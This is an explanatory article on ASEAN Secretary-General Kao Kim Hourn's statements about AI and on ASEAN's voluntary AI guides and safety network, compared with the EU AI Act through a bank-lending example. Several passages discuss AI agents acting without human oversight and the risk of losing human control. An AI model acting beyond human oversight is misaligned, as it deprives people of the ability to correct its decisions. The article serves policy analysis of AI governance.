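# Kao Kim Hourn on AI governance in Southeast Asia

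## Who is Kao Kim Hourn, and what does he say about AI?

Kao Kim Hourn is a Cambodian diplomat and academic who became Secretary-General of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in January 2023. He heads the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta and speaks for the organisation abroad. He has spoken regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. He presents it as a source of growth for Southeast Asia, warns about systems that act without human supervision, and has at least twice told audiences that there is a "shared consensus" that AI "must not surpass or replace humans".

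ASEAN was founded in 1967. Its eleven members are Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar, Cambodia and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. They decide by consultation and consensus. Officials negotiate a text, without voting, until no government objects, so a single objection can block or weaken a proposal. The preamble to the ASEAN Charter, the organisation's governing treaty since December 2008, lists consensus alongside sovereignty and non-interference among the principles members respect. This partly explains why most of what ASEAN has adopted on AI is advice that governments need not follow.

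### Career and office

Kao returned from his studies in the United States in January 1993 and, according to the ASEAN Secretariat's profile, ran a think tank dedicated to ASEAN until 2001. Cambodia was not yet an ASEAN member when he started. He then served in government as Cambodia's lead official in ASEAN's meetings of senior officials from 2001 to 2012, a Secretary of State at the foreign ministry from 2004 to 2013, and a Minister Delegate to the prime minister, in charge of foreign affairs and ASEAN, from 2013 to 2022. He also founded The University of Cambodia in 2003 and remained its president until October 2022. His official CV (ASEAN, 2026) describes the university as a mission to educate disadvantaged young Cambodians.

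His degrees are in Asian studies, political science and international studies, and he has not held a technical job. In keeping with this background, Kao's speeches present AI mostly as a matter for cooperation between states and for education, and he seldom discusses how the systems work.

He also represented Cambodia on the task force that drafted the ASEAN Charter, so he helped write the rules that now limit his office. The Asian Studies Association of Australia points out in a commentary that Article 7 makes the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of the members' leaders, the supreme policy-making body, while Article 11 makes the Secretary-General chief administrative officer. Under Article 11 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, the Secretary-General monitors whether members carry out what they have agreed, reports to the Summit each year, and presents ASEAN's views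 to outsiders within guidelines that the members have approved. He serves one five-year term. He cannot make rules for member states or punish a government that ignores an agreement, but he can tell the leaders about it, who then have to find a consensus on what to do.

Decisions on AI start with a Working Group on AI Governance, made up of officials from the member states. It reports to the senior officials of the digital ministries, who report to the digital ministers. The working group also decides by consensus. In October 2024, officials met in Phnom Penh for a workshop on guidance for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request). Khov Makara, a Cambodian secretary of state, said the working group had decided unanimously to hold it, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance*. More important matters go to the leaders.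 On 26 October 2025 they adopted the declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), a voluntary body for cooperation on AI risks, and the digital ministers later endorsed it, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

A ceremony in Manila in November 2026 illustrates Kao's role as Secretary-General, in which he receives agreements that governments have made. Ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding treaty on digital trade, on a Saturday. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) reports that the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., handed the document to Kao the next day.

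His speeches are mixed evidence of what he personally thinks. The lists of ASEAN initiatives are agreed positions that his office requires him to present, and the praise for the host country is courtesy. He has more room for his own judgement when choosing which dangers to raise and explaining why they worry him, although Secretariat staff presumably draft much of the text and some paragraphs recur across speeches.

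### From jobs to runaway agents, 2023 to 2025

AI was not among the priorities he announced on taking office. In The ASEAN's *Dr. Kao Kim Hourn* (2023), a March interview with the Secretariat's own magazine, he set out "The Six Ps": peace, prosperity, planet, people, partnerships and potential. AI does not come up in the interview. He did worry about criminals using technology. Talking to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA about human trafficking, he called for action against "this criminal side of technology", a remark reproduced in The President Post's *Kao Kim Hourn*. He was concerned there about traffickers using digital tools, not about machines going wrong by themselves.

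On 7 June 2024, Kao made an economic argument about AI to ASEAN's science ministers in Siem Reap, Cambodia. He credited automation with higher productivity and lower costs, but warned that it might affect 1.2 billion jobs and disrupt $14.6 trillion in wages worldwide within a decade. The Phnom Penh Post's *PM Hun Manet calls for people-centric AI* (2024) reports these figures without a source, and "affect" could mean anything from a changed routine to a dismissal. As a remedy, Kao offered the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (ASEAN Guide), a voluntary document that the digital ministers had endorsed in February. He called it a baseline standard.

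Other speakers that day were more pessimistic. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, spoke of fake news, intrusions on privacy and threats to social harmony. The country's science minister, Hem Vanndy, wanted people to write the rules for AI "well before the machines create them for us". Kao raised both themes in his speeches a year later.

In June 2025, Kao Kim Hourn sent a recorded message to a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. The ASEAN Secretariat's short summary, *Recorded Remarks at the 3rd UNESCO Global Forum*, lists the organisation's AI initiatives but does not yet mention any dangers.

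A month later, Kao gave his fullest account of what could go wrong with AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Kao (2025), in *Keynote Speech, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*, began with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as searching for information, writing code and sending messages. He said they had brought great efficiencies but raised serious concerns when they acted without human oversight. He also said that AI systems lack "intrinsic ethical reasoning", which leaves them open to bias, manipulation and unintended harm. He expected generative AI to bring misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures, voices or video) and cybersecurity threats. Without strong governance, he said, all this could deepen inequality, entrench discrimination and erode personal privacy.

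The middle step of this argument is the weakest. Bias usually enters a system through its training data, and a person with good moral reasoning can absorb the same prejudice from the same material. Kao uses "manipulation" to mean that somebody feeds the AI misleading input and it does what it should not, but people with consciences fall for that too. It is also not obvious that AI lacks moral reasoning, if the phrase means the ability to work through an ethical problem, since current language models do so at length when a user asks. Kao's conclusion holds up better than his premise, because as long as nobody can be sure whether that reasoning governs what the system then does, there is good reason to keep a person watching.

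### Kuala Lumpur and after

Seventeen days later, on 12 August 2025, Kao addressed three AI gatherings in Kuala Lumpur: the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit, its ministerial roundtable, and a workshop of the US-ASEAN Business Council. His *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* shortens the Shanghai passage on agents. It replaces "intrinsic ethical reasoning" with "inherent moral reasoning", keeps bias, manipulation and unintended harm in the same order, and omits deepfakes, cyberattacks and the loss of privacy.

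Kao's complaint about who gets to write the rules is new. Citing a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, he said that 118 countries, many of them in the Global South, took no part in the main international initiatives on AI governance. The sentence about a "shared consensus" is also new, and it referred to ASEAN AI SAFE, which was still a proposal at the time.

Kao warned less about AI that autumn. At a British-ASEAN summit on 6 October he described it as a possible force for "empowerment, inclusion, and resilience", in the words of Bernama's *AI Can Be A Force For Empowerment Through ASEAN-UK Collaboration* (2025). On 18 November the Malaysian news agency also published an opinion article under his name, *ASEAN's 2045 Vision, Powered by Technology Transformation*. An early paragraph lists uses of AI: Thai doctors who detect diabetic eye disease in remote areas, Vietnamese flood forecasts up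 to a week ahead, and Indonesian smallholders who ask a chatbot about their crops. The rest is mostly about data centres, digital skills, ASEAN's guides and DEFA. Kao does not mention agents without oversight or deepfakes, but he still warns that the benefits could go to those who are already well off. He calls AI "a test of our values, cooperation, and collective will". He mentions the fear of losing work to machines once, as an anxiety that training should turn into confidence.

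Newspaper articles and speeches to ministers serve different purposes, so the change of tone doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. But it shows that he doesn't always discuss AI with the alarm he expressed in July and August.

Kao returned to Shanghai on 18 July 2026. His *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026) repeats much of what he had said before. The survey of what the United States, China and the European Union are doing, the account of ASEAN's guides and the sentence on consensus all come almost word for word from his Kuala Lumpur speech. The closing passage about standing at "a defining moment" draws on his first Shanghai speech. However, his argument for worrying about AI differs from the one he gave in those speeches.

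| Theme | Shanghai, July 2025 | Kuala Lumpur, August 2025 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acting without human oversight | yes | yes | no |
| AI lacks moral reasoning; bias, manipulation | yes | yes | no |
| Deepfakes, cybersecurity threats, lost privacy | yes | no | no |
| AI "must not surpass or replace humans" | no | yes | yes |
| AI is outrunning institutions and getting harder to steer | no | no | yes |
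| "A defining moment" | yes | yes | yes |

In 2025 Kao's concern was that machines act alone and have no conscience. In 2026 he focused on institutions, saying that AI is moving at a "breakneck pace", faster than most of them can follow, and that the longer it develops without universal rules, the harder it will be to steer. This is a better argument because it does not depend on any view about what goes on inside an AI system, and it gives a reason to act early, since a rule that would be easy to adopt now may be impossible once companies and governments depend on the thing it restricts. But universal rules would have to bind states that do not want them, and ASEAN, for which Kao speaks, cannot bind any member without its consent.

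Kao's omission of AI agents from the second Shanghai speech is harder to understand. Between the two speeches, agents became much more capable and far more common, and companies now leave them to work for long stretches with little supervision. The danger he described in 2025 had therefore grown by the second speech. Perhaps a drafter cut a paragraph to make room, but the omission also removed the only support he had offered for the claim that AI must not surpass humans.

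### "Must not surpass or replace humans"

The full claim is that "a shared consensus remains" on this point "despite differing national interests". In both speeches it directly follows a sentence about global calls for an international network on AI safety, so Kao seems to mean a consensus among the world's governments, not just ASEAN's members. Both texts have footnotes for statistics and policy documents, but none for this claim.

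Kao also doesn't name an ASEAN document that contains the phrase. The science ministers who heard him in Siem Reap adopted ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024) the same day. In it they pledged transparency, fairness, accountability and "respect for human dignity and rights", but wrote nothing about AI surpassing or replacing anyone. When the leaders adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI SAFE, Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister and ASEAN's chair that year, spoke of a shared responsibility to ensure that technology continues to serve humanity, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*. In January 2026 the digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan issued the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI, an aim governments can share without agreeing on any limit to AI's capabilities.

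How far Kao's sentence goes beyond these texts depends on what he means by "surpass". If he means ability, AI has already surpassed people in many fields. Chess programs passed the best human players a generation ago, and nobody tried to forbid it. In late 2026, AI systems outdo almost everyone at many kinds of intellectual work, including research mathematics and programming, and the largest developers say they want to go further. A consensus against this would have to exclude the companies that build the systems and the governments that compete to host them.

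The word "replace" is hard to reconcile with Kao's own case for AI. The automation he praised in Siem Reap saves money partly because machines do work that people used to do. If AI must never take over a person's work, much of the growth he promises would be lost, which he plainly does not want. His proposal to train workers also assumes that some of the old jobs will disappear.

On a third reading, people should keep the final say and answer for the result, whatever AI can do. This reading fits his other statements best. ASEAN reports that at a meeting of AI Ready ASEAN, a regional training programme, he said people must remain at the heart of the region's digital transformation. The reading also fits the accountability and respect for human dignity that the science ministers pledged in 2024. A claim of broad agreement is at least plausible here, since hardly any government would defend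 the opposite in public.

Even so, authority and ability are hard to separate. A supervisor can correct a system only if she can tell when it is wrong, which gets harder as the system becomes better than she is at the task. A doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis she could have made herself is exercising oversight, but if she could not have made it and has a minute for each patient, she may be doing little more than signing it. Anyone who abandons the first reading for the third therefore still has to say which decisions need a human, what that human must be able to understand, and who checks that the review is real. Kao discusses none of this in either speech.

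## What do ASEAN's AI guides and safety network ask for?

The ASEAN Guide contains some of the detail that Kao leaves out of his speeches. In *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region that balances the economic advantages of AI against its risks. He used nearly the same sentence in Shanghai a year later.

The member states recommend that governments and companies apply the ASEAN Guide "on voluntary basis", and they add that nothing in it changes anyone's legal obligations. The Guide is therefore not a baseline in the usual sense of a minimum that everyone has to meet. Kao's term fits better if he means a common starting point, since the members also hope to bring their national frameworks closer together.

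The Guide covers commercial, non-military uses of "traditional AI", meaning systems that predict, sort or recommend. ASEAN planned it before ChatGPT was released. The Guide cites action 2.7 of ASEAN's 2021 digital masterplan, which proposed regional guidance on AI governance and ethics, although Trajano (2025) writes that the masterplan did not mention AI.

The members leave most of the balancing to companies. Their five recommendations to national governments are to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote software tools for AI governance and inform the public. None calls for a new law or a regulator. Each company decides how much risk to accept. This is an odd way to strike a balance, because the company profits from a risky system while its customers bear much of the harm.

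### Seven principles and four areas of practice

| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is involved and what data it uses, and be able to give reasons for its decisions. |
| Fairness and equity | Do not make existing discrimination worse; test regularly for bias and correct it. |
| Security and safety | Protect the system against attack, and make sure that a person can step in or the system can shut down safely. |
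| Human-centricity | Use AI for people's benefit, do not trick them into bad choices, and consider what happens to their jobs. |
| Privacy and data governance | Collect only the personal data the system needs, on a lawful basis, and control who sees it. |
| Accountability and integrity | The organisation that uses the system answers for its decisions and puts errors right. |
| Robustness and reliability | The system should work consistently and cope with unexpected input. |

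These principles can conflict. A bank that explained exactly how it detects fraud would help fraudsters, so the members accept that some systems should stay secret. They also let companies protect trade secrets. If nobody can explain how a model works, a company may instead describe the effects of the model's decisions, or document that it gives the same answer to the same input. Documenting consistency is a poor substitute for an explanation, because a customer could be refused every time without learning why.

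Companies are supposed to apply the principles in four areas. Internal governance means deciding who is responsible for what, perhaps with an ethics committee, and referring riskier projects to more senior people. The members concede that a committee may be too much for a small company. Human involvement means deciding how much the AI may do alone. Operations management covers the system from defining the problem through collecting data, modelling and checking results to daily use. Communication covers what a company tells customers and staff, and how they can complain.

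An annex turns all this into 39 questions, 23 of them on operations. The questions are adapted from a self-assessment guide published in Singapore. Companies answer the questions themselves, and the Guide does not require them to show anyone their answers.

### How much should a human decide?

A company that follows the Guide chooses the level of human involvement in roughly five steps:

1. It states what the system is for, such as cheaper or more consistent decisions, and checks this purpose against the principles and its own values.
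2. It estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. It considers livelihoods, privacy, the number of people affected, vulnerable groups, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
3. It places the system on a two-by-two grid, with severity on one axis and probability on the other, and rates the risk as minimal, medium or high.
4. It picks one of three arrangements. With a "human-in-the-loop", the AI recommends and a person decides. With a "human-over-the-loop", the AI decides while a person watches and can intervene. With a "human-out-of-the-loop", the AI decides and nobody can override it.
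5. It records the assessment and repeats it as the system and its uses change.

The third step is flawed because its definitions leave no room for medium risk when severity and probability are each rated only low or high. Risk is minimal when both are low, and high when severity is high "and/or" probability is high, which covers all four combinations. A company can make room for medium risk by treating harm as a sliding scale, but then it also decides where medium risk begins.

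The advice on the fourth step makes this worse, because the members recommend a human in the loop "in general" only for systems whose potential harm is both severe and probable. Systems whose potential harm is severe but unlikely fall outside that general recommendation, even though the definition counts them as high risk.

### A bank that uses AI to decide on loans

The members give predicting who will repay a loan as one example of an AI use that can seriously affect people. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month from shopkeepers and wants AI to answer them within minutes. If 6,000 of the applicants would repay and the system wrongly refuses only 5 per cent of those, 300 people still lose a loan every month, and some may lose their shops. Another bank might lend to them, unless it uses the same software.

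The Guide is ambiguous about harms like this one, which are severe but fairly unlikely. If the bank follows the definition of high risk, a loan officer decides every case. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours a month, or some twenty full-time staff. If it follows the general recommendation, the AI decides and a few supervisors watch. The bank could say it had followed the Guide either way, but its wage bill would be much smaller under the general recommendation. A compromise is to let the AI settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to an officer, an idea the annex raises for safety-critical systems.

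An officer who makes the decision must understand the factors behind the AI's recommendation well enough to judge whether it is accurate and fair. The members warn about "rubber stamping", in which she gets used to clicking "approve" because the system is usually right and misses the case where it is wrong. The Guide therefore addresses what the human must understand, a question Kao leaves open. But it doesn't assign anyone outside the bank to check that she actually reviews the recommendations.

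The bank also has to check its data. If most of its past borrowers were salaried men in cities, the model has learned little about women who run market stalls. Deleting gender from the records does not solve this, because the type of business or the neighbourhood can stand in for it. The members advise keeping gender and ethnicity out of the decision as far as reasonably possible, but using them afterwards to compare results between groups. The bank should then keep monitoring the model, since one trained in good years may predict poorly in a recession.

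Under the Guide, a bank that refuses a shopkeeper should tell her that AI was involved and give her a reason she can act on. The Guide's example is "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The bank should also let her correct wrong data and ask for a review. Where the AI decided alone and the consequences are significant, the members call it "reasonable" to let a human review the decision. If the bank offers no such review, the Guide gives her no other recourse, and she depends on her country's law.

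### What the Expanded Guide adds

Banks now also use chatbots, which can convincingly describe a repayment holiday that doesn't exist. In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (Expanded Guide), a supplement on generative AI. It covers six risks that the members had already identified in the ASEAN Guide: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private or confidential data, and bias.

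The advice for companies is in the section on principles. They should tell users that they are dealing with AI, keep personal data to a minimum, and build in limits that stop a chatbot from answering questions outside its purpose. They can also use "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The nine policy areas are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good. They are for officials who make policy for ASEAN as a whole, and the members say they left out recommendations to national governments. Most of the proposals are for shared definitions, further guidelines or meetings, so much of the Expanded Guide lists guidance that ASEAN might write later.

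The members propose a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident and how organisations should track, document and report one. They suggest borrowing definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and basing the need to report on the severity of the incident. Common definitions would make it possible to compare failures in Thailand with those in Laos. But the proposal creates no duty to report, so a bank whose chatbot has misled thousands of customers can keep quiet unless some other rule, such as a law on data breaches, requires it to disclose the incident.

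The members' more practical proposal is to have outside testers check AI systems, much as auditors check accounts. They acknowledge that reliable methods are still being developed and that the region will need enough independent testers. They also suggest an agreed list of testing tools and regional benchmarks (standard sets of questions with scored answers) suited to Southeast Asian languages and cultures. One candidate for the list is Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that runs benchmarks and automates part of the red teaming. ASEAN could do a lot of good here, since foreign developers have little commercial reason to test chatbots thoroughly in Khmer or Lao.

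Content provenance is a record of where a picture, recording or text came from. Developers can put a digital watermark in the content or attach cryptographic information to the file. The members admit that people can alter or remove both, and conclude that the technology needs policies and enforcement behind it. They propose that ASEAN itself only share good practice and collect examples. Watermarks mainly identify content from people willing to label it, and a fraudster can look for a tool that doesn't add them.

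Safety and alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend without causing harm. The members note that experts still disagree about how to guarantee a system's behaviour. Their proposal, which includes no budget, is for ASEAN to bring researchers together, help choose regional priorities and connect the national AI safety institutes that some members have set up.

A separate page covers dangers "for future consideration", including help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and agents that pursue goals in ways that hurt people. On loss of control, the members wrote of a "broad consensus" that current technology was not capable of it. By August 2025 Kao was describing unsupervised agents as a present concern, seven months after ASEAN's guidance had treated them as a future one.

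The Responsible AI Roadmap is for national governments and sets out steps they can take between 2025 and 2030. Kao says the digital ministers approved it together with the Expanded Guide, and that the two give member states "practical tools to implement responsible AI practices". In Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai, he does not describe any of the Roadmap's steps, but he expects ASEAN AI SAFE to help governments carry them out.

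### The safety network

The declaration on ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025) opens with a shared interest in AI's "significant potential" and in mitigating its risks, a balance Kao likes to describe. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary that pays special attention to civil society, the network is to share knowledge, coordinate research, and help governments develop national and regional safeguards. It supports the digital ministries' senior officials and the Working Group on AI Governance without replacing either.

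The declaration defines membership loosely and provides for collaboration with other ASEAN bodies, foreign governments that have formal ties to ASEAN, companies, universities and civil-society groups. The leaders told ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model" and an operating framework, and asked Malaysia, which had led the proposal, to draft a plan for the digital ministers to endorse.

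Participation is voluntary, as CADE notes, so the network cannot make a developer hand over a model for testing, order a bank to switch off a faulty one, or require a government to report an incident. It could still help by maintaining contacts between countries, though this requires funding for staff. For example, if engineers in Hanoi discovered that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Vietnamese, they would know whom to tell in Bangkok and Manila.

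The timetable for formally establishing the network has slipped. In August 2025 Kao looked forward to this happening "by early 2026", but in July 2026 he told his audience in Shanghai that it would happen "within this year". A delay of some months is unremarkable for a body whose budget and rules need the agreement of eleven governments. The Star's *The 49th Asean Summit concludes in the Philippines* (2026) reports that the leaders' next summit ended on 17 November, six weeks before the end of the year. It is unclear whether the network had been formally established by then.

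Foreign governments brought their own AI safety plans to that summit. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Australia wanted to spread its own AI safety standards in the region, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Both countries may bring expertise that ASEAN lacks, but they could also make a common approach harder if members adopt different partners' standards before ASEAN's own network is working.

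### Is a common minimum enough?

*From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), the fullest independent assessment of the ASEAN Guide, came out four months after the ministers endorsed it. Kristina Fong, an economist, wrote it for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. She praises the Guide for giving governments a shared basis for discussion, including those that had not yet started on AI policy. She also likes its emphasis on human control and the way it treats data, security, staff training and accountability as parts of one system.

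Fong's main worry is the cost. Companies that follow the Guide need people for technical checks, risk management and compliance, and large companies can spread that expense more widely. She cites research on data protection which found that the smallest firms pay the most per employee to comply. AI governance may differ, but the same reasoning applies, since a shop with eight employees doesn't have enough work for a compliance team. She suggests introducing safeguards in stages, starting with the greatest risks, and helping small firms with grants or temporary tax breaks.

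Specialists are also scarce. Fong quotes a 2023 estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short of 2.7 million cybersecurity workers, out of a worldwide shortage of four million.

She also argues that governments and companies may not be ready at the same time. Singapore leads the region in an index of government readiness for AI, but in a survey by the technology company Cisco, only 48 per cent of its firms counted as fully or moderately prepared, against 71 per cent in Indonesia. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Fong points out, Cisco asked managers at organisations with at least 500 employees how prepared they felt. Indonesian managers may simply be more confident, and the survey does not cover the small firms that concern her most.

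Fong also finds the Guide too focused on prevention. She wants victims to have legal remedies, but recognises that some members lack the laws and institutions to provide them. In the World Bank figures for 2021 that she uses, ASEAN's high-income members average the 89th percentile for the rule of law, while Cambodia is at about the 19th and Myanmar at about the 6th.

Those differences are the best argument for a light common minimum. Fong thinks that anything more ambitious would "miss the mark" in a region with no central legislature and such unequal regulators, though she warns that a voluntary approach could also prove ineffective. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the light approach to the members' different levels of digital readiness and institutional capacity. The council represents businesses, which have their own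 reasons to prefer light rules, but its point about capacity is sound because a demanding rule has little effect in a country that has nobody to apply it.

Unequal capacity is a reason to ask for a few simple things that everyone can do, such as telling people when AI has decided their case. It does not make the ASEAN Guide a good minimum, because the members wrote a long list of optional good practices, many of which only a large company could adopt in full.

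There is little evidence that the Guide has changed what anyone does. One of its six case studies is the Indonesian platform Gojek, which tests models on fixed data before using them on customers. Another is UCARE.AI, whose software predicts patients' bills at four Singapore hospitals and can show which factors mattered. But these organisations already had such practices before the ministers endorsed the Guide, and UCARE.AI credits Singapore's national framework. Several governments had their own AI policies by mid-2024. Fong finds that these partly match the Guide, but that does not show that they were based on it. Companies do not have to report whether they use the Guide, so it is hard to count those that do.

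ASEAN itself has followed the Guide most visibly. Its members recommended three steps for the region: setting up a working group on AI governance, adapting the Guide to generative AI, and collecting examples from organisations that put the Guide into practice. The working group now exists, and the Expanded Guide covers generative AI. The Expanded Guide also includes four more case studies and proposes another collection of examples, on generative AI.

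## How does ASEAN's voluntary approach compare with the EU AI Act?

In 2023, while its AI Act was still a proposal, the European Union and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to argue for similar binding rules. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, hoped to see the EU's regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored", like the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Seven people close to the talks described a lukewarm reception, according to Reuters' *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asia* (2023). Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed first, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines feared that hasty rules might stifle innovation.

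That October, journalists obtained a confidential draft of the ASEAN Guide, which ASEAN had sent to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that the draft was voluntary and had no category of "unacceptable" risk, meaning it banned no use of AI outright. ASEAN does still consider levels of risk, since it asks companies in the finished Guide to rate their own systems.

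A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU wanted "similar principles" and was not seeking full harmonisation. That was much less than van Huffelen had hoped for, and by this measure the EU did fairly well, because it shares the Guide's principles of fairness, transparency and human oversight. The two sides disagreed about whether these principles should be mandatory. ASEAN released its Guide on 2 February 2024, the same day the EU's member states formally backed the AI Act.

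### Who calls the approach "business-friendly"?

Reuters used the phrase itself and also attributed it to technology executives, who liked the lighter compliance burden. It also appears in DW's *AI regulations* (2024) and in a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post (2024).

In July 2024, two divisions of Kao's Secretariat also praised "the business-friendly ASEAN Guide" in ASEAN's business bulletin. They described the Guide as "market-driven", the label they gave to American policy, and called the EU's law "rights-driven" and China's regulation "state-driven".

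Kao does not use the phrase "business-friendly" in his main AI speeches of 2025 and 2026 or in his November 2025 article. These texts give no basis for quoting it as his, though he may well agree with his staff.

In *Special Address*, Kao (2025) said that the American AI Action Plan balanced innovation with "safety and societal responsibility", that China's Global AI Governance Initiative took a "sovereignty-focused approach", and that the EU had passed the first law to regulate AI across all sectors according to risk. He neither ranked nor criticised them, and he gave the same list in Shanghai a year later. His account of the American plan is generous, given that the plan's title begins with "Winning the Race". Kao speaks for eleven governments and has to be polite about all three powers, so the list is poor evidence of which approach he prefers.

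In his November 2025 article, Kao asked for an approach that is "uniquely Southeast Asian: inclusive, collaborative, and people-centred". These adjectives would suit almost any AI policy, and the EU describes its own aim as "human-centric AI". His example of open datasets in regional languages, including Khmer, Thai and Filipino, is more distinctive, because Southeast Asia needs them and the EU is unlikely to provide them. But collecting data helps people build AI and doesn't settle how governments should regulate it.

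### What the Act requires of a bank

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are legal but come with many duties. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves the remaining uses largely unregulated.

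| | ASEAN Guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding in all 27 member states |
| Who decides the level of risk | The company | Mostly the law, through lists of uses |
| Banned uses | None | Nine practices |
| Human oversight of lending | Recommended; the company chooses how much | Compulsory |
| Highest fine for breaking a lender's main duties | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
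| Who checks | The company | National authorities |

Under the Guide, the bank that uses AI to decide on shopkeepers' loans rates the risk itself. It has no such choice under the Act, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" among the high-risk uses. This covers a shopkeeper who borrows in her own name, but not a loan to a limited company. The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

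The developer of the loan system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank must assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to overrule the system. The Act does not require a loan officer to decide every case, so the bank might choose the cheaper arrangement, in which a few supervisors monitor the system. However, the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

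Before using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the bank to describe how and how often it will use the system and which groups the system is likely to affect. A bank that did this honestly might notice that its data include few women who run market stalls.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a shopkeeper whom the bank refuses can ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation if the decision significantly affects her rights and no other EU law already gives her one. The Guide recommends something similar, and its example of a reason she can act on is arguably more helpful, but she can insist only on the European explanation. Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, also lets her complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that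 enforces the Act, if she suspects a breach.

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a bank that neglects its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small firms pay up to the lower of the two amounts, so a lender with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. Companies that engage in a banned practice face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

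The Act's €15 million fine does not apply to a bank that skips the impact assessment, so each member state sets its own penalty for that. The Act also gives the shopkeeper no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under other laws.

### The rules that do not apply yet

Until December 2027, the bank doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timetable in December 2026 is as follows:

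| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August |
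| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that its research service has since updated, also mentions difficulties in setting up national supervision.

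Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only give Brussels more time. If she is right, European banks will face the same excessive demands sixteen months later. The delay also means that Southeast Asian governments that wanted to see how the Act works before writing their own laws will have to wait longer.

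### Should the rules be voluntary?

Defenders of ASEAN's approach usually point to its members' unequal capacity, which is also Fong's reason for a light common minimum. Kan Min Yen, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, made the same case to DW. According to ASEAN's bulletin, representatives of an Indonesian ministry and a Malaysian agency also made it at a meeting in June 2024. The EU's failure to get its own standards ready on time strengthens this argument, because it suggests that Laos could hardly manage a similar law soon.

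But DW also points out that Southeast Asian countries have copied much of the GDPR into their own laws. They have therefore passed binding rules on technology despite their unequal capacity, although it may well affect how strictly they enforce those rules.

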